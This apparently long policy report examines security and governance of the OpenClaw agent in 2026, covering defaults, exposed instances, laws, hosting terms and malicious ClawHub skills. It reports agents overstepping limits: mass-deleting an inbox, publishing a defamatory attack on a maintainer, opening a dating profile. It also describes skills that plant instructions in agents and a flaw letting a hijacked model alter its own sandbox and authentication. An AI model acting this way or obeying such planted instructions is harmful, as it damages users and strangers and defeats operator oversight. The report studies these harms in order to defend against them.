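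Krebs on Security (2026) quotes Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI safety, describing how her agent mass-deleted her inbox while she ran to her Mac mini because she couldn't stop it from her phone. She had told the agent to check with her first, but that instruction had dropped out of the conversation. A rule in the approval settings would have survived, because it isn't part of the conversation, and the software would have made the agent wait for her approval.

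If nobody answers an approval request, OpenClaw normally blocks the command. This is safe, but it prevents the agent from running such commands overnight while its operator is asleep. Version 2.0 partly solves this by letting an operator approve a recurring job once and revoke that approval later. TechSpot reports that these approvals also expire when the job's behaviour changes. The parent could therefore approve the half-hourly mail check once, and the software would ask again only if the agent started doing something else.

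Frequent approval requests also lose their effect. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, while Firefox users, who saw a different design, clicked through about a third. A default that requires approval for every command would probably train operators to say yes. Requiring approval only for deleting, paying and publishing would interrupt them less and might hold their attention.

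Amateurs find it harder to judge how safe their secrets are because they can't see the risk. A security page that OpenClaw published in May lists where the software keeps WhatsApp credentials, model keys and other logins, mostly in files in one folder. Version 2.0 masks passwords so that they don't enter the chat or the model's prompt, and it can fetch them from 1Password, a commercial password vault. An agent that runs while its owner sleeps still needs access to the vault, so the vault limits theft more than misuse.

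The same folder holds transcripts of the agent's sessions, which any program with access to the operator's files can read. This weakens the operator's privacy, but the transcripts can help trace an agent's actions to its operator. According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, version 2.0 added an incognito mode, off by default, that skips the normal transcript and erases the conversation when the gateway restarts. That default seems right for victims, though the operators most likely to turn incognito mode on include some with something to hide.

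OpenClaw Changelog's *openclaw 2026.2.22* (2026) lists a new automatic updater that operators had to switch on themselves. There was reason to be cautious, since few people would want an update as large as version 2.0 installed overnight. OpenClaw says that version alone contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted. But the project also maintains a long-term support version, which receives fixes without most of the new features. Automatically installing only those fixes would avoid most of the disruption.

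### Counting exposed instances

Outsiders can check only two of these settings at scale, binding and authentication. A scanner sends requests to millions of internet addresses and looks for replies that resemble OpenClaw's control page. Several companies did this in early 2026 and got very different totals.

| When | Who counted | Exposed instances | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | 21,639 | Web pages with one of two titles |
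| January 27 to February 8 | Cruz | Over 30,000 | Distinct instances on one port, added up over daily scans |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Instances, on 28,663 internet addresses |
| Reported February 12 | SecurityScorecard | Over 135,000 | Instances, in a later reading |
| March 31 | Censys | 63,070 | Instances in its scan records |
| Undated | A security executive, during an interview | Almost 500,000 | Results of a live search |

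Part of the difference comes from whether instances or addresses are counted. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives both of SecurityScorecard's February figures, which show 40% more instances than addresses. One server can run several copies, and a scanner may count one copy twice if it is reachable on two ports.

The figures also depend on what each search looked for. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives the query behind the January figure, and it looked for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". The project had been renamed OpenClaw the day before, so the query would have missed any copy whose page already had the new name. Cruz searched only port 18789, OpenClaw's usual port, and missed copies that used another.

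Counting over a longer period also inflates some totals. Cruz added up instances over 13 days, including many that operators had already shut down, whereas Censys took a snapshot. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, notes that SecurityScorecard's higher figure was a sharp jump from counts reported the same day. The number of operators can't have tripled in a day, so the scan must have reached more of the internet or counted differently. Censys' much lower figure seven weeks later also suggests this. The live search's figure of half a million is hard to reconcile with any of the others, and nobody can check it because the query wasn't published.

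Tens of thousands of instances were probably exposed at any one time in early 2026. They were not necessarily open to strangers, since most of those Censys found still required a token. But Cruz found that the software accepted the single letter "a" as a token, which an attacker could guess immediately. Cruz also quotes people who set up a decoy on the usual port and received the first probes within minutes. The more skilled attackers ignored the language model and sent commands straight to the gateway.

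Estimates of the share of exposed copies with known flaws also vary. Infosecurity Magazine puts it at 63%, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* puts it at 35.4%. The two figures may cover different kinds of flaw or different days. Either would mean that thousands of people had put an agent with a known flaw on the internet.

### Did it listen only locally?

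Accounts differ on why so many copies were exposed. Some press reports in February said that OpenClaw accepted connections from any network by default, and Constantinescu blamed "convenience-first defaults". Censys, however, said the software listened locally by default.

OpenClaw's default network exposure depends on where it is installed. On ordinary computers, OpenClaw's *Network exposure* gives the default as the loopback address, which only programs on the same computer can connect to. An earlier version of the documentation, preserved in *docs: recommend loopback-only gateway bind*, gave the same default. When the software detects that it is running in a container, a package that isolates a program from the machine around it, it accepts connections on all network interfaces. OpenClaw's *Security* calls this "an exposed bind".

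The exception exists because a program in a container that accepted only local connections couldn't be reached from outside the container, so the operator couldn't open the control page. The standard image doesn't open a port to the outside, so a stranger can usually get in only if the operator or the hosting platform opens one. In May, according to the release notes in *npm openclaw 2026.5.12-beta.1*, the project began treating machines rented from the hosting company Fly as containers too, which extended the open default to more remote servers.

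Docker routes traffic to opened ports around the ordinary firewall rules that many guides tell beginners to set. Even a careful operator can therefore block a port, see the rule listed as active, and still leave the port reachable from the internet.

Much of the exposure came from operators who deliberately changed the safe default. Cruz explains that they wanted to reach their agent from anywhere, so they rented a cheap server and chose the network option during setup. The control page then would not work over an unencrypted connection, but its error message included the name of the setting that turns this check off. Other operators put a second program in front of the gateway to forward traffic. The traffic then appeared to come from the computer OpenClaw was running on, which could leave the agent with no authentication.

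Other companies' instructions also overrode OpenClaw's defaults. A quick-start example from E2B, which rents isolated environments for running agents, binds the gateway to the network, sets two options that weaken its checks, and uses "my-gateway-token" if the customer hasn't supplied a token. A beginner who copies the example gets these settings instead. The writer of the most popular tutorial may therefore influence amateurs' settings as much as the maintainers do.

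OpenClaw has since closed several of these routes. It rejects traffic from an unknown program in front of the gateway, and the option to switch off device checks, one of the two options in E2B's example, no longer works. The gateway also refuses blank tokens and published placeholders. However, the audit command only warns about tokens shorter than 24 characters.

### How the defaults changed during 2026

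In January, an operator could run the software without authentication. The first version released under the name OpenClaw, at the end of that month, required a password or token. Cruz saw people still installing the older Moltbot version in the following days and could not explain why. Those people got the weaker default, so the new requirement did not protect them.

Reports of flaws then arrived faster than the maintainers could read them. AISLE, a security company that uses AI to search for flaws, counted 73 disclosed vulnerabilities by mid-February, 15 of which it had found itself. According to OpenClaw, the project received 1,309 reports between January 10 and April 30, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It published 14 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Many of the other critical reports essentially described the agent's intended ability to run commands as a flaw.

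Rejecting such reports is a reasonable way to handle the volume of reports, but it leaves the riskiest defaults out of the count of flaws. Advisories cover bugs that bypass the sandbox, but not the choice to ship the software with the sandbox off.

That spring, OpenClaw's defaults became stricter about plugins but may have become looser about commands. From the end of March, the installer blocked plugins with critical findings in a code scan unless the operator overrode the block, according to *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*. An April copy of OpenClaw's page on approvals describes running commands without approval as "now the default", which suggests that an earlier version asked first.

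A safe default protects against a hijacked agent only if the agent cannot change it. GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), from the same month, describes a flaw that let a hijacked model change protected settings, including the sandbox policy and the gateway's authentication, if it could use a tool meant for the owner. The changes would have remained after the attack.

Version 2.0, released on August 30, has much tighter controls. If a network installation would lack authentication, setup now stops before changing anything. Approvals apply only to the exact command and session that received them, and each session can run as read-only, guarded, restricted to a workspace, or with full access. TechSpot reports that the sandbox remained off by default. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* adds that a session without one of the new modes keeps its old permissions after the upgrade. This spares existing users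 an unexpected change in permissions, but people who installed the software during the January craze get the least protection.

In September the project announced the results of an audit by the security company Trail of Bits. The audit was part of a programme with OpenAI, a major donor to the foundation, that pairs engineers and AI models with open-source maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed repairs across 19 projects in the programme's first week. For OpenClaw, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) lists 24 confirmed flaws: two of high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. The maintainers fixed every flaw that required action.

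Several of the flaws concerned permissions. A restriction on one step of a task did not always carry over to the next, and an agent that was already running could keep access its operator had withdrawn. Fixing these flaws helps operators who set restrictions but does little for amateurs who never set any. Steinberger wrote in the spring that most of the hardening concerned threats between users sharing one agent, which most people never face.

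### How much a default can do

Suppose, for illustration, that a million people run OpenClaw and 5% of them ever change a setting. A sandbox that is off by default would protect at most the 50,000 people who change a setting, while one that is on by default would protect at least the other 950,000.

The second figure is too optimistic, because a sandbox makes some tasks fail, which gives people a strong reason to look for a way to turn it off. If 40% of the 950,000 run into such a failure and half of those turn the sandbox off, 190,000 stop using it and 760,000 still have it on. The safe default would do worse than the unsafe one only if almost 95% of the 950,000 turned the sandbox off.

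The share of operators protected may still overstate the benefit of the safe default, because those who turn the sandbox off are likely to be the ones who give their agents the most to do. If each of the 240,000 unprotected operators creates ten times as much risk as a protected operator would without the sandbox, the default covers 76% of operators but only about 24% of the risk, which is still a lot for a one-line change.

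The 5% figure has some basis in an informal survey by the interface researcher Jared Spool, who asked Microsoft Word users for their settings files. Of the several hundred who sent one, fewer than 5% had changed anything. Automatic saving was off by default, and users assumed that Microsoft had a reason. Spool later learned that a programmer had simply filled the file with zeros. The finding may not apply to OpenClaw 2.0, which lets people change settings by asking the agent. When a beginner asks why a task failed, the agent may offer to change the setting that blocked it.

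Defaults have large effects in other fields. *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, studied an American company that began enrolling new staff in its pension plan unless they declined. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among similar staff who had to sign up. A 2019 review of 58 studies by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had a substantial effect on average, but that the effect varied widely. The effect on agents is probably smaller, because an operator notices at once when an agent can't open a file, while pension savers rarely notice their default from one month to the next.

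The closest precedent for unsafe defaults on home devices is Mirai, the malware that infected cameras and recorders in 2016. It tried a short list of factory usernames and passwords on any device it could reach. Manos Antonakakis and colleagues estimated in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017) that it held about 600,000 devices at its peak. Its operators used them to flood other people's servers with traffic, and in October 2016 an attack on the internet company Dyn made many large websites hard to reach. Most owners noticed nothing and had little reason to change their passwords. OpenClaw's random tokens prevent this exact attack, except when users copy a token from a tutorial.

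### Laws on default passwords

California was the first American state to respond with a law. Since January 1, 2020, it has required makers of connected devices to include reasonable security features. A device that people can log in to from outside the home network meets that standard if it has a unique password or makes the user create a new one before first use. Britain's rules, in force since April 29, 2024, ban universal default passwords and require makers to state how long they will supply security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

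Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether either law reduced infections. The effect would be hard to measure because manufacturers sell the same models in many countries, which prevents a clean comparison, and old cameras stay in use for years. One clear advantage of the laws over suing or warning owners is that a regulator can buy a camera, switch it on and see whether it breaks the rule.

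Neither law covers OpenClaw as a free download, because both regulate physical products. They might cover a small box sold with an agent already installed, though the British rules exempt most ordinary computers. The approach would also need adapting, because a ban on shared passwords concerns one setting with an obvious right answer and places almost no burden on the buyer, whereas a rule about sandboxes or approvals would have to specify which tasks need them.

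### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, goes further by covering software as well as devices. Manufacturers must sell products with "a secure by default configuration". Where it suits the product, they must also turn on automatic security updates and give users an easy way to opt out. If these duties applied to the OpenClaw Foundation, it would have to justify leaving the sandbox and the updater off by default.

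They probably don't. After open-source groups lobbied lawmakers, the Act gained a separate category, the "open-source software steward", for an organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use but doesn't sell it. The foundation appears to fit, since it looks after the project and companies build products on the code.

A steward must document a policy for secure development and for handling vulnerabilities, and cooperate with the authorities on request. To the extent that it takes part in development, it must also report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. It must report serious incidents that affect the systems it provides for development. It has no duty to ship safe defaults, and the authorities cannot fine it for breaching the Act.

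Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws since September 11, 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the Act applies from December 11, 2027. The article on stewards' duties, including reporting, also takes effect then, so under the Act's wording the foundation seems to have no binding duties before that date.

From that date, a company that sells a product built on OpenClaw in the EU will have to make its default settings secure, but amateurs who download the free version will have no such guarantee. The company might contribute its safer settings to the shared code, which would help free users too, or it might keep them in the paid product to give people a reason to buy it.

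### Forks and useless agents

If the foundation turned the sandbox on by default, anyone could publish a fork with it off, but operators who dislike the default wouldn't need one because they could change the setting in a minute. The default protects people who wouldn't bother to change it, and they are unlikely to look for a fork. Forks are a much stronger objection to a limit that operators can't turn off. Such a limit could do harm by driving impatient users to copies that receive security fixes late or never.

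Forks can also be safer than the original. Nvidia's NemoClaw wraps OpenClaw in a policy that lets the agent contact a short list of services, including Telegram, GitHub and some model providers. Nvidia's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) explains that the software intercepts requests to any other service and lets the operator decide whether to allow them. However, NemoClaw is optional, and the amateurs who need it most are also the least likely to have heard of it.

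The other common objection is that making an agent safe makes it useless. Aikido's *Why trying to secure OpenClaw is ridiculous* compares securing OpenClaw to childproofing a kitchen by removing the knives and the stove. An agent has to read emails and web pages to be useful, and any of them may contain an attack. The maintainers concede part of this, since some of their own security work took features away from ordinary users.

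That concession is hard to reconcile with their reply to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper by twenty researchers who attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Steinberger complained that the researchers gave the agents administrator rights, disabled the guardrails, allowed broad access to commands and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get by default. The researchers did choose to grant administrator rights. But OpenClaw ships with no sandbox, and since at least April it has run commands without asking. If those conditions make a test unfair, they are questionable defaults for beginners.

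The kitchen comparison also implies that every agent needs every tool. The parent's agent only needs to read messages from one sender and write to one Telegram chat. It could work just as well in a sandbox, without permission to delete anything. Setup could begin with narrow permissions like these and prompt the operator to widen them when the operator first asks for something that needs more. The operator could then understand the reason for each prompt.

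The objection has more force for an open-ended agent. Jack Luo told his agent to explore and connect to platforms for agents, and the experiment would have been pointless if the agent had asked him before every step. Asking before it opened each new account would have interrupted him only occasionally and could have prevented the dating profile. OpenClaw's command approvals are poorly suited to enforcing that rule, because they check commands on the computer, and an agent can open an account by filling in a web form.

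## Terms of hosting companies, skill marketplaces and websites

An agent that opens an account through a web form usually has to accept the website's terms of service, the contract between a company and its users. The company writes these terms, decides whether a customer has broken them, and can suspend an account within minutes without going to court. It doesn't have to prove negligence, and a rude but lawful post may still break a site's rules on harassment. But the company can act only against its own customers, so a hosting company can switch off a server it rents out but not an agent running on someone's own laptop.

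Terms of service help most with one of the four steps of enforcement, reaching the person, because the company controls the account whichever country its owner lives in. How much they help with the other three depends on the kind of company.

| Company | What it can notice | Whom it can identify | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | Exposed control pages, floods of traffic, complaints from outsiders | The customer who pays for the server | Loss of the server |
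| Skill marketplace | Malicious code or instructions in a skill | The account that published the skill, often under a pseudonym | Removal of the skill, a ban on the publisher |
| Website where the agent acts | The agent's behaviour on that site | An account, sometimes with an email address or phone number | Removal of posts, loss of the account |

### Hosting companies

In early February 2026, the security company Hunt.io looked up who ran 2,500 of the internet addresses where it had found an exposed OpenClaw control page. Its report, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), found that 98.6% of them were on commercial hosting and only 20 were on the networks of internet access providers. Three companies hosted 73.9% of the sample: DigitalOcean (880 addresses), Alibaba Cloud (660) and Tencent (307). Hunt.io suggested that hosts' abuse departments could notify the affected customers.

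These shares describe only exposed instances. Home routers normally block connections from outside, and OpenClaw on an ordinary computer accepts only local ones, so a scan rarely finds agents on home computers. In a hypothetical population of a million copies, 900,000 run at home and 100,000 on rented servers. If 20% of the servers but only 0.03% of the home computers are exposed, a scan would find 20,000 servers and 270 home computers. Commercial hosts would then account for 98.7% of the exposed instances but only 10% of all agents.

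Hosts' terms can be stricter than the law of negligence. DigitalOcean's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) makes customers responsible for violations by anyone who uses their account, even "on an unauthorized basis". If a hijacked agent sends spam from a DigitalOcean server, the operator has broken the rules, however careful they were. DigitalOcean doesn't have to consider whether the operator should have foreseen the attack, as a court would in a negligence case. It can also act against uses that the policy doesn't mention.

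Akamai, which runs the hosting service Linode, leaves more room for judgement. Under its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), it can end service after repeated violations or a single material one, but it may consider a customer's ability and willingness to comply, including any procedures for preventing or removing prohibited activity. Few amateurs have such procedures, but one who answers a complaint within an hour shows some willingness to comply.

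The *Acceptable Use Policy* of SUZKO, a small host, is among the stricter ones. It says that a customer caught running malware or fraud will lose the account the same day, without a refund, and that SUZKO will forward the relevant logs "where they need to go". Forwarding logs could help a victim, since operators can delete their own records. MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the rented server after the attack on Scott Shambaugh, and nobody else is known to have kept a record of the operator's messages.

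A host may not notice a breach of its terms. DigitalOcean's *Droplet Policies* describes the company's rented servers, called Droplets, as "completely unmanaged", with no direct access for its staff. From outside, the company can see how much traffic a server sends and where. An agent that publishes one defamatory post sends less data than a short video call, so the host would probably learn of the post only from a complaint. Shambaugh didn't know which host to complain to.

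A flood of traffic is much easier to detect. A server usually sends one because somebody has broken into it. *My Droplet Is Sending an Outgoing Flood or DDoS* explains that DigitalOcean then cuts off the server's normal internet access but lets the customer in through a recovery console. This seems a good model for hijacked agents because it protects strangers at once and still lets the operator retrieve their files. It also keeps the logs in place until the operator deletes them.

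Hosts could find exposed control pages by scanning their own addresses and match each result to a paying customer. Evidence from hacked websites suggests that notifying those customers would help. In a 2012 experiment, Marie Vasek and Tyler Moore sent reports about websites spreading malware to the sites' owners and hosting companies. After 16 days, 62% of the sites with a detailed report were clean, compared with 45% of those without a report. Reports with little detail worked about as well as sending nothing. A useful notice to an OpenClaw operator would therefore name the open port and explain how to close it. If that failed, the host could restrict the server's connection, which worked well when an internet provider did it to home customers with infected cameras.

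Hosts can also make a safe installation the easiest one. DigitalOcean sells a server with OpenClaw already installed, and Alibaba Cloud and Tencent began offering similar products in early 2026. DigitalOcean runs the software in a container and creates a unique access token for each customer, which matters because OpenClaw in a container accepts outside connections by default. Its product documentation also describes a firewall that limits the rate of incoming requests. The container protects the server from the agent, but even a perfect one does not protect the email account that the operator connects, so the agent can still forward the parent's school emails to a stranger.

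DigitalOcean has a commercial reason to get this right, since a customer who loses their passwords may leave. It has less reason to worry about the people an agent bothers, because they are not its customers.

### Checking who rents a server

A hosting company usually knows its customers by a payment card and an email address, which may not prove who they are. Banks have to check their customers' identities, and the US government has considered a similar rule for cloud companies. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write one, mainly because foreign hackers were renting American servers. The department's proposal, published in January 2024, would require cloud companies to establish whether each customer is foreign. They would have to verify foreign customers' identities and record details such as their names, addresses, phone numbers, means of payment and IP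 addresses. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

Even a final rule would do little about most amateur operators. Once a host had established that a customer was American, it would have no duty to verify the customer's name, and an agent running on a home computer has no host. The rule might help someone trace a foreign operator, but only if they already knew which company rented out the server.

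China offers a rough comparison, because Alibaba Cloud and Tencent require real-name registration for servers in mainland China. Together they hosted 967 of the 2,500 addresses in Hunt.io's sample. Some of those servers were outside the mainland, but it seems clear that registering under a real name doesn't make operators close open ports. Identity checks make it easier to trace who was responsible after a harm, but they also create stores of personal data like the one hackers stole in South Korea. They add almost nothing to a host's ability to deal with exposed instances, because the host can already email the customer or cut off the server without knowing whether the name on the account is real.

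### How malicious skills reached ClawHub

Skill marketplaces mainly police the people who publish skills. A malicious skill usually first harms the operator who installs it, and may then harm the operator's contacts.

ClawHub is OpenClaw's own marketplace. At the start of February 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on it and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. An update to Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) put the total at 824 by February 16. The marketplace had meanwhile grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share fell from about 12% to just under 8%.

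Most of these skills tricked users into installing malware themselves, which required no flaw in OpenClaw. For example, a skill for summarising YouTube videos came with professional-looking documentation whose "Prerequisites" section told the user to install another program first. On Windows, that program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't open. On a Mac, the user had to paste a command into the terminal. Either way, the program stole passwords and other data.

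Some of the disguises seem well chosen for beginners. Koi counted 29 skills with names that resembled "clawhub", to catch people who mistyped it, and 28 disguised as automatic updaters. A beginner who followed the official advice to keep software up to date could have installed one of the fake updaters.

VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that any GitHub account more than a week old could upload skills, and that researchers traced 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts by February 5. One account had uploaded 677 of them. The total of 1,184 is higher than Koi's later one, perhaps because the researchers treated copies and deleted packages differently. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) counts 76 malicious skills because it includes only those its researchers had confirmed by hand, and they did not have time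 to check everything their software had flagged.

Banning the few accounts involved may not solve the problem, because publishers can come back under new names. The same researchers saw attackers republish identical skills that way. A one-week wait would not deter a patient attacker. A higher barrier, such as a deposit or a limit of five new skills a month for new publishers, would have made it much harder for one account to upload 677 packages, and few hobbyists would have noticed the limit.

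### Screening skills

ClawHub first responded with a button for reporting skills, which OpenClaw's creator introduced on February 2 or 3, according to Secure Blink's *Open Claw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills*. From February 7, ClawHub also sent every new skill to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs and uses a language model to describe what the code does. Under the system OpenClaw announced, ClawHub approved harmless skills automatically, put a warning on suspicious ones but left them available, and blocked malicious ones. It rescanned every active skill daily.

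OpenClaw warned that a skill that told an agent in plain English to do something malicious wouldn't match any known virus. So in June it added SkillSpector, an Nvidia scanner that looks for hidden instructions and for gaps between what a skill claims to do and what it does. An AI agent now weighs the results from VirusTotal, SkillSpector and ClawHub's own code scan, then rates the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. According to OpenClaw, the agent also writes a "Skill Card" that shows users who published the skill and what it can do.

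ClawHub's rules cover more than malware. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* also bans skills that open new accounts after a ban, mass-post, or spend money without clear human approval. These rules protect people who never installed anything, and a marketplace can enforce them by reading the skill. However, they apply only to what people publish, so an operator can still write a few sentences telling an agent to post the same message on 50 forums without any marketplace seeing the instructions.

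Malicious skills kept getting onto ClawHub. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found five that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One had about 22 megabytes of meaningless characters after the malicious command, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. Two others repeated the fake prerequisites that Koi had described more than three months earlier, and ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of the two. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

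The remaining two contained no conventional malware. One, which offered advice on banks and brokers, contained instructions for the agent to recommend products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The other had agents pool their operators' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet. The publisher bought a new token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents, and then launched it to the public, who could mistake the agents' purchases for real demand. Outsiders who had never heard of the skill were the most likely to lose money.

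Screening is also weak against skills whose online instructions change later. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, describes how a security company built a harmless-looking skill that told agents to fetch their remaining instructions from a web address. The skill passed the checks of popular marketplaces in June, and the company then replaced the content at that address. Rescanning the skill daily would not help, because the skill itself had not changed. A marketplace could ban skills that load instructions from elsewhere, but it would lose many useful ones that read online documentation.

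### When scanners disagree

Scanners often disagree, so using more of them does not necessarily give a clearer answer. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of the three scanners on 67,453 skills. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and all three flagged just 468. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills but only 14 of the 206 that ClawHub finally judged malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of them.

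Koc and one co-author work for the OpenClaw Foundation, and the other four work for Nvidia. They argue that the scanners look for different things, so a marketplace needs several of them. This is plausible, but the data cannot show which scanner was right. A language model gave the final verdicts after reading the scanners' results, and the published dataset has no human judgements to compare those verdicts with.

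ClawHub also rated 25,504 of the skills, or 38%, as suspicious. With warnings on so many skills, users will soon stop reading them, much as Chrome's users clicked through most warnings about security certificates.

*Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that creates voice messages and passes an access token, which works like a password, as part of a command. One scanner rated this a serious risk and blocked the skill. SkillSpector passed it but flagged missing warnings as a medium-severity problem, and two other scanners passed it without mentioning the token. An expert can tell from these results that the skill is useful but handles a password carelessly. An amateur who sees that three of the four scanners passed the skill will probably install it.

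A marketplace has to decide how many scanners must flag a skill before it is blocked. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that on skills.sh, a larger marketplace, at least one scanner flagged 19.29% of skills, but all five flagged only 33 of the 27,111 they had all analysed. Blocking every skill that any scanner flags would remove about one in five, including many from honest publishers, while requiring all five flags would remove about one in 800, and an attacker could get through by evading just one scanner. A sensible middle course is to block skills when there is strong evidence of malware and hold other risky ones for human review, though thousands of new uploads a day would make that review expensive.

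### Skills that outlast their removal

Taking a skill off a marketplace doesn't remove it from the computers of people who have installed it. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers who copied popular skills on skills.sh, waited until people had installed the copies, and then added code to steal passwords. One family of skills had 1.7 million installs, a figure that counts repeat installs by the same user. The companies involved removed the skills they knew about, but each user still had to delete their own copy.

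Copies also spread to other sites. In November, Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reported that one fake version of a popular skill was still on skills.sh after passing three security scans. The attacker's original account was gone, but ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) cites a count of 487 public code repositories that still contained the malicious files. Of these, 413 were forks, and 20 belonged to real developers whose repositories the attacker had altered with a stolen GitHub login.

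When Google finds that a Chrome extension is malware, it can disable the extension on computers that already have it. OpenClaw could similarly check installed skills against a public list of malicious ones every day and disable any that matched. Koi released a free skill that checks for the malicious skills it has identified, but only operators who already worry about them are likely to install it. Making such a check the default would protect nearly everyone else. Whoever maintained the list would be able to disable software on other people's computers, so operators would need a way to see which skills were blocked and override those decisions.

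### GitHub and open-source projects

Websites where agents act are better placed to protect third parties, because the harm often happens on their pages. GitHub's terms have long required a human to create each account. A person may set up a "machine account" that performs only automated tasks if they accept the terms on its behalf, give a valid email address and take responsibility for its actions. Each person can have one free machine account alongside a free personal one.

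MJ Rathbun's GitHub account could have met these conditions if its operator had set it up. The operator would then have been responsible for the account, so GitHub would not have needed to find out whether the agent or the operator had decided to attack Shambaugh. GitHub also requires users who collect personal information from the site to respond promptly to complaints and removal requests. The agent had gone through Shambaugh's past code, so he might have used this rule to demand an answer from the operator. The operator could have lost only the account for ignoring him, but an operator who wants an agent to contribute to scientific software needs that account.

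Individual projects add their own rules. LLVM, which makes widely used programming tools, adopted a policy in early 2026 similar to matplotlib's. Contributors may use AI, but a person must read and review the result before asking anyone else to review it, and agents may not act in the project's spaces without human approval. Maintainers can't verify that a person has read the result, but the rule still saves them time because they can close an obviously automated contribution without assessing the code.

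Matplotlib's rule worked the same way, but Shambaugh, the volunteer who applied it, became a target. Projects could reduce this risk by closing such requests from a shared account, so that an agent or operator has no individual to target.

GitHub also lets a project temporarily restrict comments and contributions to established users, previous contributors or the project's own team. The project doesn't have to identify agents, because the restriction applies to humans and agents alike. But it also shuts out human beginners, for whom matplotlib had reserved the task that MJ Rathbun took.

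### Moltbook

Moltbook reverses the usual rule by inviting agents to post and asking humans to watch. An agent registers itself and receives a link. Its operator uses the link to claim the agent by posting a code on the social network X. This ties each claimed agent to a human's social media account, which gives Moltbook more information about an agent's operator than most websites have. Moltbook also limited agents to one post every half hour, which its software could enforce without evaluating the content of posts.

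Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, and the terms introduced afterwards reportedly make users solely responsible for whatever their agents do. Like DigitalOcean's policy, these terms do not let operators blame the software. But Moltbook can impose only light penalties, because a banned operator loses an audience of other people's agents while the agent can keep working everywhere else.

The link between an agent and its owner was also less reliable than it looked. A flaw in Moltbook's database exposed 1.5 million tokens, as Ruan notes, and anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. Until Moltbook replaced the tokens, a post under an agent's name was poor evidence that the agent or its owner had written it. The security company Wiz, which discovered the leak, found only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents.

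### Telling agents from people

A site that wants to restrict agents first has to recognise them. The easiest agents to recognise are those that identify themselves, either in the label that a browser sends with each request or with a cryptographic signature. Sites can also check whether a visitor's IP address belongs to a hosting company, look for traces of automation in the browser, and watch for behaviour unlike a person's. MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of unbroken activity would have been a strong signal, but only after the agent had been active for more than two days.

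These signs all work poorly against an agent on a home computer. OpenClaw can browse at a human pace from the operator's own internet address, using a browser where the operator is already logged in. Puzzles meant to distinguish people from bots no longer help much either. In a 2023 study by Andrew Searles and colleagues, people read distorted text correctly between 50% and 84% of the time, while the best bots were correct almost 100% of the time.

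Some agents may also hide that they are agents. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent posed as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon could sue one company over one product, but a shop that discovers an OpenClaw agent can only close the customer's account. The next agent may behave quite differently because its operator has given it different instructions.

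Even a fairly accurate detector can block more people than agents, because people usually far outnumber agents. Suppose a million people and 10,000 agents visit a site, and its detector catches 90% of the agents but wrongly flags 1% of the people. The site will block 9,000 agents and 10,000 people. If it demanded stronger evidence, it might flag only 0.1% of the people but catch only half of the agents. It would then block 5,000 agents and 1,000 people.

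These errors affect some groups more than others. People who use a virtual private network share IP addresses with bots, and software that helps disabled people browse can look like automation. In a 2023 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of the essays as AI-written. A website that banned accounts on such evidence would ban many people because of how they write English.

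Sites can avoid some of this by regulating behaviour. A limit of ten messages an hour to strangers stops an agent from sending thousands, and few humans would reach it. It also doesn't affect harmless agents, such as one that reads pages aloud to a blind user. But limits on volume don't prevent a single damaging act. MJ Rathbun needed only one post, and Andrew's agent removed a stranger from the gym's waiting list with one cancellation.

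### Bans without appeal

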